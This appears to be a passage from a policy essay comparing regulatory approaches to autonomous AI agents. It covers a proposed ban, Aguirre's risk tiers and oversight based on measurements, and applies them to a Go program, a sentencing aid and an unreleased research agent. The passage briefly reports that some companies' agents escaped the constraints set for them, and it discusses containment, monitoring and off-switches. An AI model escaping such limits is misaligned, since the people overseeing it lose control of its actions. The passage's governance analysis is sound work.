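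Engin and Hand suggest a similar compromise, in which the AI Act's risk tiers set the basic duties, while the oversight within each tier depends on measurements. A company would then know its main obligations in advance, and a falling override rate might lead to more frequent audits without moving the tool into a different legal class.

### Refuse one class altogether

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that no form of oversight would make the most autonomous agents worth building. They distinguish five levels of autonomy by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At the middle levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, or decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

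"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines an agent as fully autonomous only if it can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". This is much narrower than the grid's definition of autonomous operation. A device that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor operates autonomously, but it doesn't write its own software, so the paper's argument doesn't apply to it.

The paper considers how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient, but they pose greater risks to privacy, safety and security. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches that developers did not foresee, and steps that each seem safe can combine into something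 harmful. Mitchell and colleagues also recall that in 1980 US computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that fully autonomous agents could teach us about human intelligence and compensate for human error, and that AGI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone builds AGI, people should keep some control over it. They find no clear benefit that requires giving up control. They reason about each value, with examples, but don't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm.

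The incidents of 2026 support their concern about agents that get around limits, but also show why a ban would be hard to write. Ordinary coding agents routinely write and run new code, so a ban on that alone would cover widely used products. If the ban covers only code that goes beyond predefined constraints, its scope depends on whether the constraints hold. OpenAI's agents escaped such constraints, which the company had not expected.

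Feng and colleagues would allow careful development of level 5 agents in closed environments, where their actions can't affect the outside world. They also say that human intervention may make the results worse on some very complex tasks. A ban would be easier to enforce if it targeted a condition that an inspector can check, such as running an agent's own code with open internet access and no tested way to stop it. This would still permit contained tests, which developers use to find out whether an agent can escape.

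### Count three properties together

Aguirre considers systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence the most dangerous. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex real-world tasks without significant oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. An approval button that a customer can remove therefore doesn't lower the system's autonomy rating. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide scope and can do tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

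| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and features such as an off-switch that nobody can remove |
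| RT-4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ban in the top tier would last until countries agreed to lift it. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if nobody proved them at fault. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, that it used little compute, or that it had safety guarantees. This would give companies a financial reason to leave out at least one of the three properties.

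These tiers have an advantage over most of the alternatives because some of their duties begin before training, when the model can't yet have harmed anyone. But assigning tiers by counting properties gives some strange results. Aguirre rates MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2, with registration and independent audits. An AI expert in virology that only answers questions would be in RT-1, though Aguirre concedes that it should probably go higher. Companies also need a definition of "strong" that they can apply. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats generality as a matter of degree, so companies near a boundary would face much the same uncertainty as under dimensional governance.

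### Three systems compared

The next table applies each approach to a Go program that plays people online, a sentencing aid that gives judges a risk score, and an unreleased agent that writes and runs training code inside an AI company. Some placements are judgement calls because several proposals lack detailed tests.

| Approach | Go program | Sentencing aid | Unreleased research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
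| The grid | Applied, autonomous | Applied, human in the loop | Research, autonomous |
| Impact, by listed use | Minimal risk | High-risk | Probably not listed |
| Capability | Below the thresholds | Below the thresholds | Probably above them |
| Autonomy certificate | Level 5 | Level 1 | Level 4 or 5 |
| Dimensional governance | High autonomy, but trivial decisions | Authority grows if judges defer to the score | High autonomy and authority, so intensive monitoring |
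| Ban on fully autonomous agents | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if its code can exceed set limits |
| Aguirre's tiers | RT-1 | RT-0 or RT-1 | RT-3, or RT-4 above the compute cap |

The Go program's high autonomy rating should not affect its oversight. Its worst output is a bad move, so neither approval nor constant monitoring would protect anyone.

For the sentencing aid, the important difference is that the high-risk class imposes duties on data and oversight, while under RT-0 nobody would have to check the score before courts used it. The approaches based on autonomy rate the aid low because a judge makes the final decision. That is a weak reason for light rules, since judges often use such scores badly. A regulator should require evidence that the tool is accurate for different groups of defendants and that judges sentence better with it than without it.

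The research agent needs oversight that a list of uses would probably not trigger. A capability threshold could make the company assess the model's risks before anyone uses it, and Aguirre's tiers would require approval even earlier. The grid also shows that nobody approves the agent's individual actions, so the company needs containment and live monitoring. It matters much less whether the agent's certificate is for level 4 or level 5, because an agent that asks for approval once a day can do almost as much between requests as one that never asks, and the company would have to contain both.
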